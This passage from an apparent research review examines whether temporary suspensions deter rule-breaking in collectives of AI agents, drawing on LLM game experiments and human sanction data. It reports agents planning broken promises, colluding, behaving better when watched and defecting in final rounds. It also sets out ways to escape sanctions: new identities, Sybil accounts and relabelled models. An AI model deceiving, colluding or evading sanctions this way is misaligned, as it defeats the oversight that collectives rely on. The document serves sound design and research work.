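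Distrust can also fall on agents that did nothing wrong. After a single failure in the first game, Opus and Sonnet checked the whole team. GPT-5.1, by contrast, aimed 48% of its checks at the culprit, compared with 7% when it had no memory of earlier games. A formal suspension at least limits the loss of influence to a named agent.

### Exclusion for one round

In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) tested a very short exclusion in simulated groups of four, aiming to reproduce an experiment with people. All the agents ran on GPT-4o. Each agent received 10 points per round and decided how many to put into a common fund, which the game doubled and divided equally. The group earned the most if everyone contributed, but each agent earned more by keeping its own points.

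The groups changed after every round. In one condition, agents could send an anonymous note about a groupmate to that agent's next partners. In another, they could also vote to exclude someone before a round began. An agent that received two votes was excluded for that round and earned nothing.

The exclusion is short but severe. If all four agents contribute everything, each earns 20 points. An agent that keeps its 10 points while the others contribute earns 25, so free-riding gains it 5 points, while a round of exclusion loses it 20. Ignoring discounting, the threat deters free-riding if the chance of exclusion is more than a quarter.

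The agents did not respond to this threat under the basic prompts, which gave each agent a personality and asked it to think about what its partners were like. They contributed more with notes than without, but adding the vote made no significant difference.

The result changed when Cross and colleagues also asked each agent for the best strategy to maximise its long-term earnings. Contributions were then significantly higher with exclusion than with notes alone, and they rose from round to round, whereas they fell with neither notes nor exclusion. When a prompt asked agents about their feelings, contributions were higher with notes alone than with the threat of exclusion.

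This is some of the best evidence that temporary exclusion can influence language-model agents because they expect to lose something from it. The rules were the same under every set of prompts, but only the agents that thought about future earnings contributed more when the others could exclude them. However, Cross and colleagues added prompts until the agents behaved like the people in the original experiment, so the result shows what GPT-4o can do with the right instructions, not what it does by default. Exclusion also always came with notes about past conduct, and Cross and colleagues did not vary its length.

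When the agents could also discuss the game before each round, contributions were about 7% higher than with notes and exclusion alone, and the difference was largest in the first round. The agents may have followed a norm they had just agreed on, which is closer to obeying a stated rule than to fearing a penalty.

### Agents that do not look ahead

No suspension, however long, can deter an agent that considers only the current round. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) found this kind of single-round reasoning in Qwen3-8B, a small open model that writes out its thoughts before answering, as it played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players got 3 points if they cooperated and 1 if they defected, while a lone defector got 5 and the other player got nothing.

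In some rounds, the model estimated the probability q that its partner would cooperate, then calculated that it would earn 3q points on average by cooperating and 4q + 1 by defecting. It defected because 4q + 1 is always larger. The calculation is correct for a single round, but it leaves out how the partner will respond later. This is equivalent to setting the discount factor to zero in the formula for the length of a suspension.

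Jung and colleagues then added a reminder that the best choice for one round may not produce the highest total score. Qwen3-8B had cooperated 53 percentage points more often with generous partners than with exploitative ones, and the reminder raised this difference to 80 points. Llama-3.1-8B, which does not write out its reasoning as Qwen3-8B does, barely changed. It cooperated more often after its partner had exploited it than after both had cooperated.

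A collective that relies on suspensions could therefore remind its agents how much influence they would lose over the full term. But an agent needs the same foresight to notice that a suspension would fall in a quiet period or that a larger prize is coming. A prompt that makes suspensions a stronger deterrent may also make agents more likely to time their violations around such opportunities, so designers should test these prompts with prizes that vary.

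Some agents keep breaking rules even when it is against their own interest. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten language-model agents competed in a tournament for karma, a score for how well the memes they chose did. The two agents that most often chose the most harmful memes finished in the last two places. Nine of the ten would have earned more karma if their most harmful choices had done as well as their harmless choices did on average. Yet a penalty in one round did not lead agents to choose more safely in the next.

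Increasing the suspension length T may do little to deter such agents, because they already lose more than they gain from the violation. A suspension could still limit the harm they do, but the collective would have to change their conduct by other means, such as clearer instructions or further training.

Agents that punish one another may also choose the wrong targets. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents could pay to reduce one another's earnings. This option usually increases cooperation among people, but it reduced cooperation among the models tested, which had up to 32 billion parameters. Some agents punished the most conspicuous contributor at the start, before anyone had a record.

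The experiment also varied the sanction's name, using words such as "fee", "deduction" and "punishment", while keeping its price the same. Cooperation fell because of the sanction's economic cost, not its name. This is another reason to let a program impose suspensions according to a published rule, although today's larger models might choose targets better.

### The last rounds

In theory, an agent that plans ahead and knows when an interaction will end follows the rules until shortly before the end and then breaks them. Language models vary widely in whether they do this.

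*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) studied Gemini Pro agents that each choose how much to produce. In one version with two agents, each produces 5 units in the one-shot equilibrium, but both earn more if each produces 3.75. The agents started at 5 and had both moved to 3.75 by round 5.

The agents knew the game would last ten rounds. In round 9, one agent raised its output to 4.5, which increased its payoff for the round from 28.1 to 30.4. In round 10, it stopped cooperating entirely and produced 5.25, its best response. In their written reasoning, the agents calculated how many rounds remained.

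In a separate test, Yao and colleagues forced one agent to overproduce in round 6. The other raised its own output in response, then returned to 3.75 once its opponent had cut back. In the last round, however, agents stop punishing because it can no longer benefit them. A collective that relies on its members to sanction one another would then lose its enforcement when violations become most attractive.

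These agents had help from their prompts. Yao and colleagues were testing whether agents could cooperate, and in a sample prompt for a related game they explained the benefits of cooperation and told the agent to punish a partner that exploited it. The results therefore show that a capable model can plan around a known end, but they provide little evidence of how often models do so without such advice.

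A broader comparison, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), covers 25 models and 7,668 cooperation games of ten rounds each. In the last round, when nobody could punish them any more, some models cooperated less than in earlier rounds, while others still cooperated most of the time. People in repeated prisoner's dilemmas usually cooperate in only 10% to 20% of final rounds.

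Fear of a later penalty in the game cannot explain cooperation in the last round. The reasoning of the models that kept cooperating referred to fairness and mutual benefit, which suggests a disposition acquired in training. Their reasoning may also have overlooked that no penalty could follow the last round. The distinction matters because a disposition to cooperate could persist as a model gets better at planning, whereas an oversight probably would not.

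Jung and colleagues tested five small models that knew the exact number of rounds. Many defected early or switched back and forth, rather than following the human pattern of cooperating at first and defecting near the end. A reminder about total scores delayed the first defection in Qwen3-8B but had a weaker and less consistent effect in Llama. For such models, the risk of defection may be no higher in the last rounds than in the others.

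Hiding the end also seems to remove the incentive, as theory predicts. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma for 15 rounds and saw the current round number but not when the game would end. They cooperated in 89% to 95% of cases through the last round. The models and games differ from those in the other studies, so this is not a direct test. A collective could test this directly by telling some agents the end date and hiding it from otherwise identical ones.

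### Violations planned in advance

Timing a violation requires an agent to plan it before acting. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such plans in groups of five agents that played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced what it would do and then made its choice. It could break its announcement without penalty.

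How often agents broke their word depended heavily on the game. GPT-5.2 broke its word 97% of the time in a game about splitting a restaurant bill, but only 15% of the time in a game where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. In the model and game combinations where agents broke the most announcements, more than 90% of the breaks were already in their private plans. But GPT-5.2 had planned fewer than 5% of its breaks in a game where one agent has to volunteer for the good of all.

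Agents can evidently write down a plan to mislead others and then carry it out. But the last prompt before the agent's choice repeated its plan, which may have encouraged it to follow through. Some broken announcements were also harmless. In the restaurant game, Llama-4-Maverick agents usually announced that they would order an expensive meal and then ordered a cheap one, which left the group better off.

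The plans covered only the current round. Shi and colleagues did not test whether an agent would behave well for several rounds while waiting for a larger prize. Their method would suit such a test if the game had prizes of different sizes and a suspension for broken promises. Researchers could then see whether an agent mentions the prize, the length of the suspension or when it would return in its private plan. An agent that suspects someone is reading its plan may leave these out, so its conduct would be better evidence than the plan.

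An experiment by Jung and colleagues suggests that some agents respond to whether others will learn of their conduct. They told models playing a single-round game either that their choice would go on a public record or that it would stay anonymous. Models that write out their reasoning cooperated about 12 percentage points more often when the choice was public, while the difference for other models was only 4 points. No later round followed, so being told about the record was enough to change behaviour.

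When the choice was anonymous, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against partners with the highest possible reputation than against those just below it. They may have seen the most trustworthy partners as the easiest to exploit. The models were choosing whom to defect against rather than when, but both choices require recognising when a violation will be profitable and safe.

### After enforcement ends

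A suspension reforms an agent only if the agent behaves better after its influence returns. In *PAVE*, Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) observed agents in a simulated town before and after a period of supervision. A fire breaks out in a café, and the agents have good reason to cross the street against a red light. In one scenario, scripted traffic officers stand at two intersections and tell the agents to hold back.

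GPT-4o agents broke the traffic rules at 5% of opportunities when they were within three tiles of an officer, and at 65% when they were more than 12 tiles away. Part of this difference came from an instruction in their prompts to treat a distant officer as a smaller risk.

The next day, when the fire and the officers were gone, agents broke the rules at between 4% and 9% of opportunities, depending on the model. After the same fire without officers, the range was 3% to 8%. Yehia and colleagues conclude that the officers' effect did not last, although they say elsewhere in the paper that authority continues to deter after enforcement ends.

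The results of Yehia and colleagues do not show whether a sanction has a lasting effect. Once the fire was out, the agents had little reason to cross on red, and violations were already so rare that even a lasting effect could hardly have reduced them further. To test for one, researchers have to tempt the agents again after the sanction ends. Yehia and colleagues also describe no penalty for disobeying an officer, so the agents may have been following instructions rather than avoiding a loss.

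Agents can also keep behaving the same way after the reason for it is gone. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), pairs of language-model agents learned to collude for a reward. The researchers then stopped the reward and, in one version, told the agents they had done so. The agents kept colluding. When the researchers wiped both agents' memories at the same point, the collusion ended in every case.

The experiment removed a reward rather than imposing a penalty, but it suggests a weakness of suspensions. Because an ordinary suspension leaves the agents' memories intact, two agents that colluded successfully before it may start colluding again afterwards, even if collusion is no longer rewarded. The collective could give them different partners when they return, or check their joint decisions more closely for the first few rounds.

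## Do temporary suspensions change what people do afterwards?

The agents in the simulated town had little reason to break the rules again once the fire was out. People who serve a suspension usually return to the same temptations, so their records are better evidence of whether a penalty has a lasting effect.

Suspensions can reduce offending in several ways. A suspended person is absent and so has less chance to offend, an effect called containment. Going through the penalty may also teach people that it is worse, or more likely, than they had thought. And if the next offence would bring a harsher penalty, they have more reason not to offend again.

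### Comparing people on either side of a threshold

*Speeding, Punishment, and Recidivism* (Gehrsitz, 2017) examined about 2 million drivers who committed a major traffic offence in Germany in 2012. Those who temporarily lost their licences were more likely to offend again within a year than those who kept them, even after adjustment for age, sex and region. But the authorities suspend the worst drivers, who would probably have offended more anyway, so this difference doesn't show that suspensions cause offending.

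Gehrsitz avoided this selection problem by using a little-known rule. A driver who exceeded the speed limit by at least 26 km/h twice within 365 days lost their licence for a month, even if neither offence alone called for a suspension. A driver whose second offence came on day 366 usually kept their licence. Drivers just either side of the 365-day threshold are otherwise alike, so a difference in their later conduct is probably due to the suspension.

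The comparison would fail if drivers waited for day 366 before speeding again. Offences would then jump just after the threshold, but Gehrsitz found no jump. Few drivers seem to have known the rule, and the count started only when the first penalty took legal effect, typically 66 days after the offence.

Among 31,400 drivers whose second offence fell within about six months of the threshold, those covered by the rule were about 3 percentage points less likely to offend again in the following year. The authorities made exceptions, so some drivers covered by the rule kept their licences. Allowing for this, Gehrsitz estimates that an actual suspension reduced reoffending by about 5 percentage points, or a fifth of the average rate of 25.4%.

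### Absence, threat or experience?

The time suspended drivers spent off the road does not explain this result. Gehrsitz followed them for an extra month to make up for it, and the effect was about as large over 15 months as over six.

A greater threat does not explain it either. Drivers on both sides of the threshold had received the same fines and penalty points and faced the same penalties for another offence. Suspended drivers had learned about the 365-day rule, but they did not wait for the new count to run out before speeding again.

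The remaining explanation is the experience of a month without a licence. Among drivers who fell under the rule but avoided suspension, 26.1% reoffended, compared with 23.8% of suspended drivers and 26.4% of those outside the rule. This comparison is weaker than the main one because drivers who escape a penalty may differ from those who don't, but it supports the same explanation. The suspended drivers may have found losing a licence worse than they had expected. In the deterrence formula, this would mean they had underestimated v.

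The study compares a month's suspension with none, so it cannot show whether two months would have worked better. Evidence from fines suggests that being caught matters more than the size of the penalty. In *Learning from Law Enforcement*, Dušek and Traxler (2020) used speed-camera records covering more than a million cars. After a ticket, the rate of speeding fell by a third and reoffending fell by 70%, while higher fines had little further effect.

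### Do longer suspensions work better?

Roblox, an online games platform, tested this in 2024 by randomizing the length of suspensions, which removes the selection problem. *In Suspense About Suspensions?* (Gleason, Leavitt and Daly, 2025) describes two experiments. In the first, users lost access for either an hour or a day after their first violation in a month. In the second, users lost access for either one day or three after their second violation in a month.

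| | One day instead of one hour | Three days instead of one |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the experiment | 511,304 | 262,745 |
| Share reoffending after the shorter suspension | 27% | 47% |
| Change in reoffending with the longer suspension | −6.7% | −8.1% |
| Change while the longer suspension was in force | −33% | −26% |
| Change 14 days after the start | −5.7% | −7.2% |
| Change 21 days after the start | −3.1% | −4.6% |

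Longer suspensions worked slightly better, partly because they kept users away for longer. Gleason and colleagues counted violations from the start of each suspension, so users with the longer one had less time to offend. Among users who reoffended, the longer suspension delayed the next violation by roughly 10 hours in the first experiment and 12 in the second. It had locked their accounts for an extra 23 and 48 hours, respectively, so the extra time locked out could by itself explain the delay.

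The counts are also cumulative, so a user who reoffended on day 3 still counts as a reoffender on day 21. In the first experiment, the effect nearly halved between day 14 and day 21. This suggests that users with the longer suspension were catching up, and that the suspension only postponed some of the violations it seemed to prevent.

Some users reoffended while they were suspended, and Gleason and colleagues conclude that they probably switched to other accounts. The longer suspension had the least effect on habitual offenders. In the first experiment, it reduced reoffending by 12.6% among users with no earlier recorded violations, but by only 4.4% among those with five or more.

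The length of an editor's first temporary block on Wikipedia made no detectable difference to whether they were blocked again. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019), in *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members*, followed 6,026 editors after their first temporary block for offences such as personal attacks or edit warring, in which editors repeatedly undo each other's changes. Half of all blocks on the site lasted a day or less.

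This finding is weaker than the Roblox result. Moderators chose the length of each block, and if they gave longer blocks to worse offenders, that could hide a deterrent effect. An effect as small as the one on Roblox would also be less than 3 percentage points here, which a study of this size could easily miss.

### Leaving the community

In the paper's main analysis, 38.5% of the Wikipedia editors were blocked again within six months of their first block (the introduction gives 18%). In the same period, 30% stopped taking part in discussions, a third of them during the block. Longer blocks drove more editors away, with 30% leaving within a month, compared with 24% after shorter ones.

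Departures can make a penalty look more successful than it is, because someone who has left can't reoffend. Editors who contribute more also have more chances to break a rule. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil therefore paired each reoffender with a reformed editor who had made at least as many contributions after the block as the reoffender made before being blocked again. Even in this comparison, the reoffenders had been more active before their first block. Very active editors were also less likely to leave during a block. In a collective of AI agents, the most useful agents may likewise be both the hardest to replace and the least affected by a suspension.

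Moderators shortened the blocks of about 15% of blocked users, usually by less than a day. These editors, and those who apologised, were much less likely to reoffend, while editors who challenged the moderators' reasons reoffended more. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil suggest that people behave better when they consider a penalty fair. But moderators mostly shorten blocks for editors who admit fault and convincingly promise to change, so they may have picked editors who would have reformed anyway.

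A suspension can also change conduct in ways that reoffending rates don't measure. A study of 34,258 users of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, found that they posted about 12.7 more answers than expected in the six weeks after a first temporary ban. *Badges, Bans and Building Better Behavior* (2026), a summary from Purdue University's Mitch Daniels School of Business, describes these answers as shorter, more negative and less logical. Users whom the site had recognised with badges or highlighted answers instead posted fewer but better answers. The increase in posting and the drop in quality were largest after the first ban and shrank with later ones.

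### Penalties that expire

In Quebec, each traffic conviction adds demerit points to a driver's record, and the points lapse after two years. A driver who reaches 15 points loses their licence. In theory, drivers should take more care as they approach the limit and less as their points get closer to lapsing.

Bad drivers collect more points, which hides much of the deterrent effect of a threatened suspension. *Incentive Mechanisms for Safe Driving* (Pinquet, Dionne and colleagues, 2011) analysed the records of 41,290 licence holders. The risk of another violation rose with the number of points up to seven, when a driver was 2.65 times as likely to commit one as a similar driver with none. The risk then fell, and at nine points it was 19% lower than at seven. Drivers with nine points are probably worse drivers to begin with, which suggests that the threat reduced their violations by more than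 19%.

The licensing authority writes to drivers once they pass the seven-point mark, so the letter may have made them aware of the threat. Drivers may also have changed only enough to avoid tickets. Accident risk kept rising up to ten points, and Pinquet and colleagues suggest that some drivers near the limit may have watched for radar without driving more safely. Their accident figures also include crashes that were not the driver's fault. Similarly, if a collective measures only detected violations, its agents could appear to behave better when they have only become better at hiding violations.

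In *Assessing the Impact of Deterrence on Road Safety*, Chandler (2012) used the records of almost 3 million Quebec drivers to test whether drivers become less careful when their demerit points expire. Chandler compared drivers who had the same number of points, some of whom were about to have three removed because an old conviction was expiring. The table shows how many committed a violation in the two months after the month of expiry.

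| Points before the expiry | Three points lapsed | No points lapsed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.2% | 8.1% |
| 14 | 10.7% | 5.9% |

Drivers with eight points or fewer did not become less careful when points lapsed, which fits the idea that the threat of suspension affects drivers only when they are near the limit.

The result for 14 points is less reliable than it looks because Chandler excluded everyone who had lost their licence between 2006 and 2010. A driver who stayed at 14 points and committed another violation was likely to lose their licence and be excluded, while one who had just fallen to 11 points could commit the same violation and remain in the data. This makes the drivers who stayed at 14 points look more careful than they were. The problem is smaller at 10 points, where a single violation rarely leads to the loss of a licence.

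Drivers near the limit also committed more violations in the two months before their points lapsed. The two groups may have differed for some other reason, but the rules also gave drivers an incentive not to wait for their points to lapse. New points counted from the date of conviction, not the date of the violation, so a driver could delay the case until the old points had gone. Convictions took three to four months longer when drivers stood to lose their licence, which Chandler sees as evidence of deliberate delay. A collective can prevent this by dating each violation from when it happened.

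The Quebec results are the closest human counterpart to the agent that waits for an old offence to leave its record. However, they concern many small reductions in care and don't show that drivers postponed particular offences until a chosen date.

The threat's deterrent effect can also fade across a whole population. SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, cites a 2012 meta-analysis which found that demerit-point systems reduced violations and accidents, but that the effects seemed to disappear in less than 18 months. SWOV attributes this to drivers' low chance of being caught.

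### Sellers with a damaged reputation

A negative rating on eBay has no fixed term, but it reduces a seller's business much as a lower influence weight reduces an agent's say. *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortacsu, 2010) followed individual sellers over time and found that their weekly sales were growing by 5% before their first negative rating and shrinking by 8% after it. Further negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first and had much less effect on sales.

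In a model from an earlier version of the paper, Cabral and Hortacsu attribute the faster arrival of later bad ratings to a fall in effort. A seller whose reputation has already suffered has less left to protect and so takes less care. If this is right, the penalty strengthens deterrence before the first offence but weakens it afterwards. Following the same seller over time rules out fixed differences between good and bad sellers as the cause, but something else, such as financial trouble, could still have made a seller's service worse and led to all of the bad ratings.

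Sellers also received more negative ratings than usual just before they left the market. They may have stopped caring about a reputation they would soon not need, like the agents that overproduced in their last rounds. Or the bad ratings may have driven them out. The timing alone doesn't show which explanation is right, and a collective would face the same uncertainty if an agent misbehaved shortly before its operator withdrew it.

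### Why AI agents may respond differently

The German drivers changed because they remembered living through a month without a licence. An agent that starts each task with an empty memory cannot remember a past suspension, though its operator may. The agent could read a record of the suspension, but this may not affect it the way the experience affected the drivers.

People's reactions to suspension on Wikipedia and Zhihu also seem to depend on shame, resentment and a sense of belonging. A language model can write an apology without any of these, and some models accept blame for things they did not do, so an agent's apology is probably a less reliable sign of future conduct than a Wikipedia editor's.

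Agents may be more responsive than people in another respect. The German traffic regulations fill 3,290 pages, and drivers did not exploit the 365-day rule even after they had lost their licences under it. A language-model agent could read the whole text, find the rule and work out the first day on which it could offend again without triggering it. The human evidence may therefore understate the risk that agents that plan ahead will time their violations.

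A driver also cannot cheaply produce an identical driver with a clean record. Roblox users came closer to doing so by switching accounts.

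## Who is penalised if an agent can forget, be copied or return under a new name?

A collective has to record a suspension against something it can identify. With a person, the account, the memory of the penalty and the temptation to offend again mostly belong together. With an AI agent they can come apart, so a penalty can have four different targets:

- A running instance is one copy of the program at work on one task.
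- An account is the name or cryptographic key under which an agent votes, and it carries the agent's record.
- The underlying model is the trained network that produces the agent's answers. Many agents can run on the same one.
- The operator chooses the model, writes the instructions and decides whether the agent stays in service.

An instance can react to a suspension only if it learns of it, usually from the text it reads before it acts. The operator or the collective can add a line to that text saying, for example, that the agent has no vote until round 40, and why. Stored notes can carry this information from one task to the next, but the operator can delete them or go back to a copy saved before the violation.

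Reducing an account's influence limits the harm it can do, but it changes later conduct only if whoever controls the account cares about that influence.

A developer can retrain a model on recorded violations and suspensions, so that new instances are less likely to break the rules even with an empty memory. A collective that rents its models usually can't do this, and the change would affect every other customer of the model. The operator can act more quickly by changing the agent's instructions, switching to a different model or withdrawing the agent. If the operator receives what the agent wins, the penalty has to reduce the operator's gains to deter violations.

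The right target for a sanction depends on what caused the violation. Suppose six of ten agents run on one model, each for a different operator, and one of the six leaks confidential documents. If its operator's instructions caused the leak, suspending the model would remove five innocent agents and most of the votes. If a flaw in the model caused it, suspending one account would leave five agents that may do the same. To investigate the cause, the collective can give the model neutral instructions for the same task and give the operator's instructions to another model.

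### A protocol for agents that may not remember

Johnson designed the Deliberative Curation protocol for agents that may have no memory of past sanctions. A proposed entry goes into their shared knowledge base if no established agent objects within a few hours. If one objects, reviewers can discuss the entry and then vote for or against it or abstain, without seeing one another's votes. The entry is accepted if the weighted total is high, rejected if it is low, and sent to an arbiter if it is in between.

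An agent's weight combines two scores. The first is α/(α+β), where α counts the agent's good outcomes, such as an accepted contribution, and β counts its bad ones. Both counts start at 1. The second score depends on which agents trust it, and trust from well-trusted agents counts for more. The protocol also sets a minimum and a maximum weight, so a bad reputation alone never removes all of an agent's influence.

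In Johnson's simulation, both counts shrink by about 1% per round while an agent is inactive. The agent's average score stays the same but becomes less certain. For example, an agent with α = 19 and β = 1 has a score of 0.95. After 100 idle rounds, the counts are about 7 and 0.4 and the score is still 0.95, but a bad outcome would now lower it to 0.84, compared with 0.90 before the break.

Unlike in Cairn, waiting therefore doesn't restore a bad reputation, but it does make one easier to repair. An agent with α = 1 and β = 19 has a score of 0.05, and one good outcome raises this to 0.10. If the agent first stays idle for 300 rounds, one good outcome raises it to 0.53. The designer could limit this effect by stopping the decay when α and β add up to 5, so that the same outcome would raise the score only to 0.21.

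Besides the weights, the protocol has sanctions that escalate from warnings to limits on how much an agent can do, then suspended privileges and finally a ban. Serious violations, such as secret coordination, count for more than poor content. Agents and operators can look up the rules and their current status at any time, and not knowing them is no excuse. At the higher levels, the protocol notifies the operator, who can pause the agent, fix the problem and resume.

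The quarantine for faulty agents is separate from this ladder. Random mistakes, such as badly formatted or duplicate submissions, suggest a malfunction, while errors that vary with the quality of the entry under review suggest intent. During quarantine, an agent's contributions go to a low-priority queue.

Johnson expects the ladder to deter attentive operators and agents that remember, and to contain the rest. But Johnson reports that no agent reached even the first level of sanctions in the simulation, which ran 30 times for 500 rounds in each of two scenarios. Johnson suggests that the weights had already reduced the influence of bad agents, or that the thresholds were too lenient. However, the results tables show that 3.3% of honest and faulty agents received serious sanctions in one scenario and 6.8% in the other, and they give the same figures for a version without any sanctions. Because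 these figures contradict the statement that sanctions never occurred, they can't be used to estimate how often the ladder would punish innocent agents.

In the simulation, weighting votes helped contain malicious agents. With 10% malicious agents, 82.6% of accepted entries were good when votes were weighted, compared with 79.4% when all votes were equal. With 20% malicious agents and fewer honest ones, the figures were 80.7% and 73.8%. Hiding the votes until everyone had voted made a larger difference, more than 8 percentage points in both scenarios.

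### Partners that remember too much

Memory can also cause trouble after a suspension ends if other agents still hold the offence against the returning agent. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents play four games that reward cooperation, and varied how many past rounds of moves the agents could see, from 0 to 80. The agents played in groups of two or three for up to 500 rounds, with every agent in a group running on the same model. The study used seven open models with up to 120 billion parameters.

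Agents with no history mostly failed to cooperate. Cooperation was usually highest when they saw a few rounds of history. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, it declined as they saw more. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time with two rounds and 21% with 80. Liu and colleagues also count some much smaller declines among the 18, such as Mistral-7B's drop from 38% to 35% in a game about trusting a partner with money.

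The content of the history mattered more than its length. In the trust game, the researchers kept the history at 80 rounds but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds in which everyone had cooperated. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested. When an agent that saw two rounds played one that saw 80, the agent with the longer memory cooperated less, by 28 percentage points for Llama-4-Scout.

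Written reasoning often made the decline in cooperation worse, apparently because agents listed past betrayals to justify retaliation. But training Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits raised its cooperation in all four games, including three that the examples did not cover. This suggests that agents can keep a long record and still forgive if they consider the long-term benefits.

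These games had no suspensions, and no agent saw a notice that an offender had served its penalty, so the study can't show how agents would treat a member that returns on schedule. It does give a reason to expect that if the others can reread every detail of the offence, restoring an agent's vote won't restore its influence in debate, and the real penalty will last longer than T.

A collective could keep the full record in the program that sets the weights and give the agents only a short summary, with the number of offences and the date the last suspension ended.

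### Telling copies apart

In an open collective, where strangers can join over a network, an offender's operator may be able to open another account for it. Douceur proved that this is hard to prevent without a central authority that vouches for identities. The proof holds even when every message arrives and nobody can forge another member's signature, so real networks are harder to protect.

Without an authority, a collective can test whether two accounts belong to different parties by setting a task that one party couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within a minute. But the task must be easy enough for the weakest honest member, so an operator with 1,000 times that member's computing power can pass for 1,000 members. If the collective tests accounts at different times, the operator can reuse the same computers and pass for any number of members.

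Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem. If an account needs five members to vouch for it, five dishonest members can admit as many false accounts as they like. Even a single attacker with few resources can get several identities admitted if honest members test newcomers at different times. It presents a different identity to each group of five honest members, and all five vouch for it. With 60 honest members, the attacker can gain 12 identities.

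Douceur concludes that large open networks need an identity authority, possibly an indirect one, such as the body that allocates internet addresses or the maker of a chip with a built-in key. A company that runs all the agents in its collective already acts as that authority, because it knows how many copies it has started and can suspend them all. The problem is most serious when agents from many operators vote together.

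### Why newcomers have to pay

Even if every operator used only one name at a time, a suspended agent could still drop its name and return as a newcomer. Friedman and Resnick (2001) worked out how a community can respond in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. In their model, players from a large population meet in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player loses 1. Some players leave after each round and new ones replace them. Everyone can see the past conduct attached to a name.

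If names are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rules in the previous round, which is enough to make nearly all of them behave. But if players can change names freely, a player can defect, take a new name and receive the friendly treatment that newcomers get.

The community could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after any defection, whoever was responsible. This works in theory, but it fails as soon as someone defects by accident, which happens in almost every round in a large population. The practical solution is for newcomers to cooperate with established players, who are allowed to defect against them some of the time, so that a player with a good reputation has something to lose by abandoning its name.

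Over a whole lifetime in the game, the dues reduce the average player's total payoff by about 0.5. If 10% of players leave in each round, the average payoff per round is about 0.95 instead of 1. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium can do much better when the population is large and mistakes are rare but do occur. An established player must expect to do sufficiently better than a newcomer, or it will offend and start again under a new name. True newcomers also get the lower payoff, because nobody can distinguish them from returning offenders.

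Withholding influence from newcomers is least wasteful when it benefits established members. A vote provides some of this benefit automatically, because agents with full weight gain influence while newcomers have none. The collective still loses the newcomers' good judgment until their votes count.

### What a new name does to a suspension

The same difference limits what a suspension can deter. With δ = 0.95 and v = 1, an agent that has just received an eight-round suspension will lose influence worth 6.4 if it serves the full term. If it can instead buy a new identity for 0.5 and wait three rounds with zero weight, the wait takes away influence worth 2.7. The total loss is then only about 3.2, so the agent will return under a new name.

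This agent will serve a suspension of three rounds, but it will escape any longer one, including permanent removal, by taking a new name, and its loss will be 3.2 whatever the term. If the collective catches half of all violations, it can deter only those with a prize of up to 1.6, down from 3.2. The new name also clears the agent's record, so penalties that escalate with each offence start again from the lowest level.

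A longer probation for new identities reduces the advantage. The table shows its effect on the eight-round suspension, again with half of violations caught. The last column assumes that 5% of members leave each round and honest newcomers replace them.

| Probation at zero weight | Loss from returning under a new name | Largest prize deterred | Members on probation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 rounds | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0% |
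| 3 rounds | 3.2 | 1.60 | 14% |
| 5 rounds | 4.8 | 2.40 | 23% |
| 7 rounds | 6.2 | 3.12 | 30% |
| 8 rounds | 6.9 | 3.20 | 34% |

With seven rounds of probation, the suspension again deters a violation with a prize of 3. But 30% of the collective's members then have no vote, although none of them has done anything wrong. At eight rounds, an offender does better to serve its suspension than to return under a new name, so a longer probation would only make more newcomers wait.

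These figures assume that the operator registers the new identity after the suspension begins. If it registers a spare in advance, the spare can complete its probation while the original agent is still voting. The operator then loses only the 0.5 needed to replace the spare, as in the top row of the table, and a suspension of any length would deter misconduct only for prizes up to 0.25. A waiting period therefore has to be combined with either a limit on how many identities one operator can hold or a requirement that each new identity do work that the collective checks.

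An agent with an excellent record has more to lose than the table suggests if its reputation gives it extra weight, because a newcomer may need hundreds of good answers to reach the same position. The sanction therefore protects the collective best against its most trusted members and least against those whose reputation is already poor.

### Gradual entry

A new identity can gain voting weight gradually, as in *Internet 3.0*, instead of going from no vote to a full one. If its weight rises evenly from zero to full over 14 rounds, this discourages returning under a new name about as much as seven rounds at zero weight. Newcomers wait longer for a full vote but have some influence almost from the start, and the collective can see how they use it before much depends on them. *Internet 3.0* proposes letting a new identity gain influence faster if its operator puts down a deposit or secure hardware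 confirms which program is running.

Giving newcomers even a small weight allows a Sybil attack. If a new identity has a twentieth of the weight of an established one, an attacker with 21 new identities can outvote one established agent. Johnson's protocol limits this by barring newcomers from reviewing until they have completed a set number of interactions. But Johnson points out that an attacker can use a program to create thousands of identities, and that waiting does little to stop a patient attacker. The protocol would also need measures such as registration charges and limits on how fast anyone can create identities.

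### Limits on agents that share a model

A collective can cap the combined weight of all agents that run on the same model or belong to the same operator, so that extra copies bring no extra votes. MiniRep, for example, limits the influence of groups of clones.

However, a cap on an operator's combined weight can cancel out a suspension. Suppose an operator has five copies of an agent and a cap of 2, so each copy has a weight of 0.4. If the collective suspends one copy and leaves the cap at 2, the other four rise to 0.5 each and the operator loses no influence. To prevent this, the collective has to lower the cap to 1.6 during the suspension.

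A limit by model is also unfair to independent operators that happen to choose the same popular model, and the collective may not be able to tell which model an agent uses. Idowu and colleagues describe a developer that shifts 1% of the parameters in its sanctioned "Model A" and releases the result as "Model A.1" to clear its reputation. There is no accepted rule for how much a model must change before it counts as new. A limit by operator avoids that question but requires the collective to know who the operators are.

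### Deposits and single-use identities

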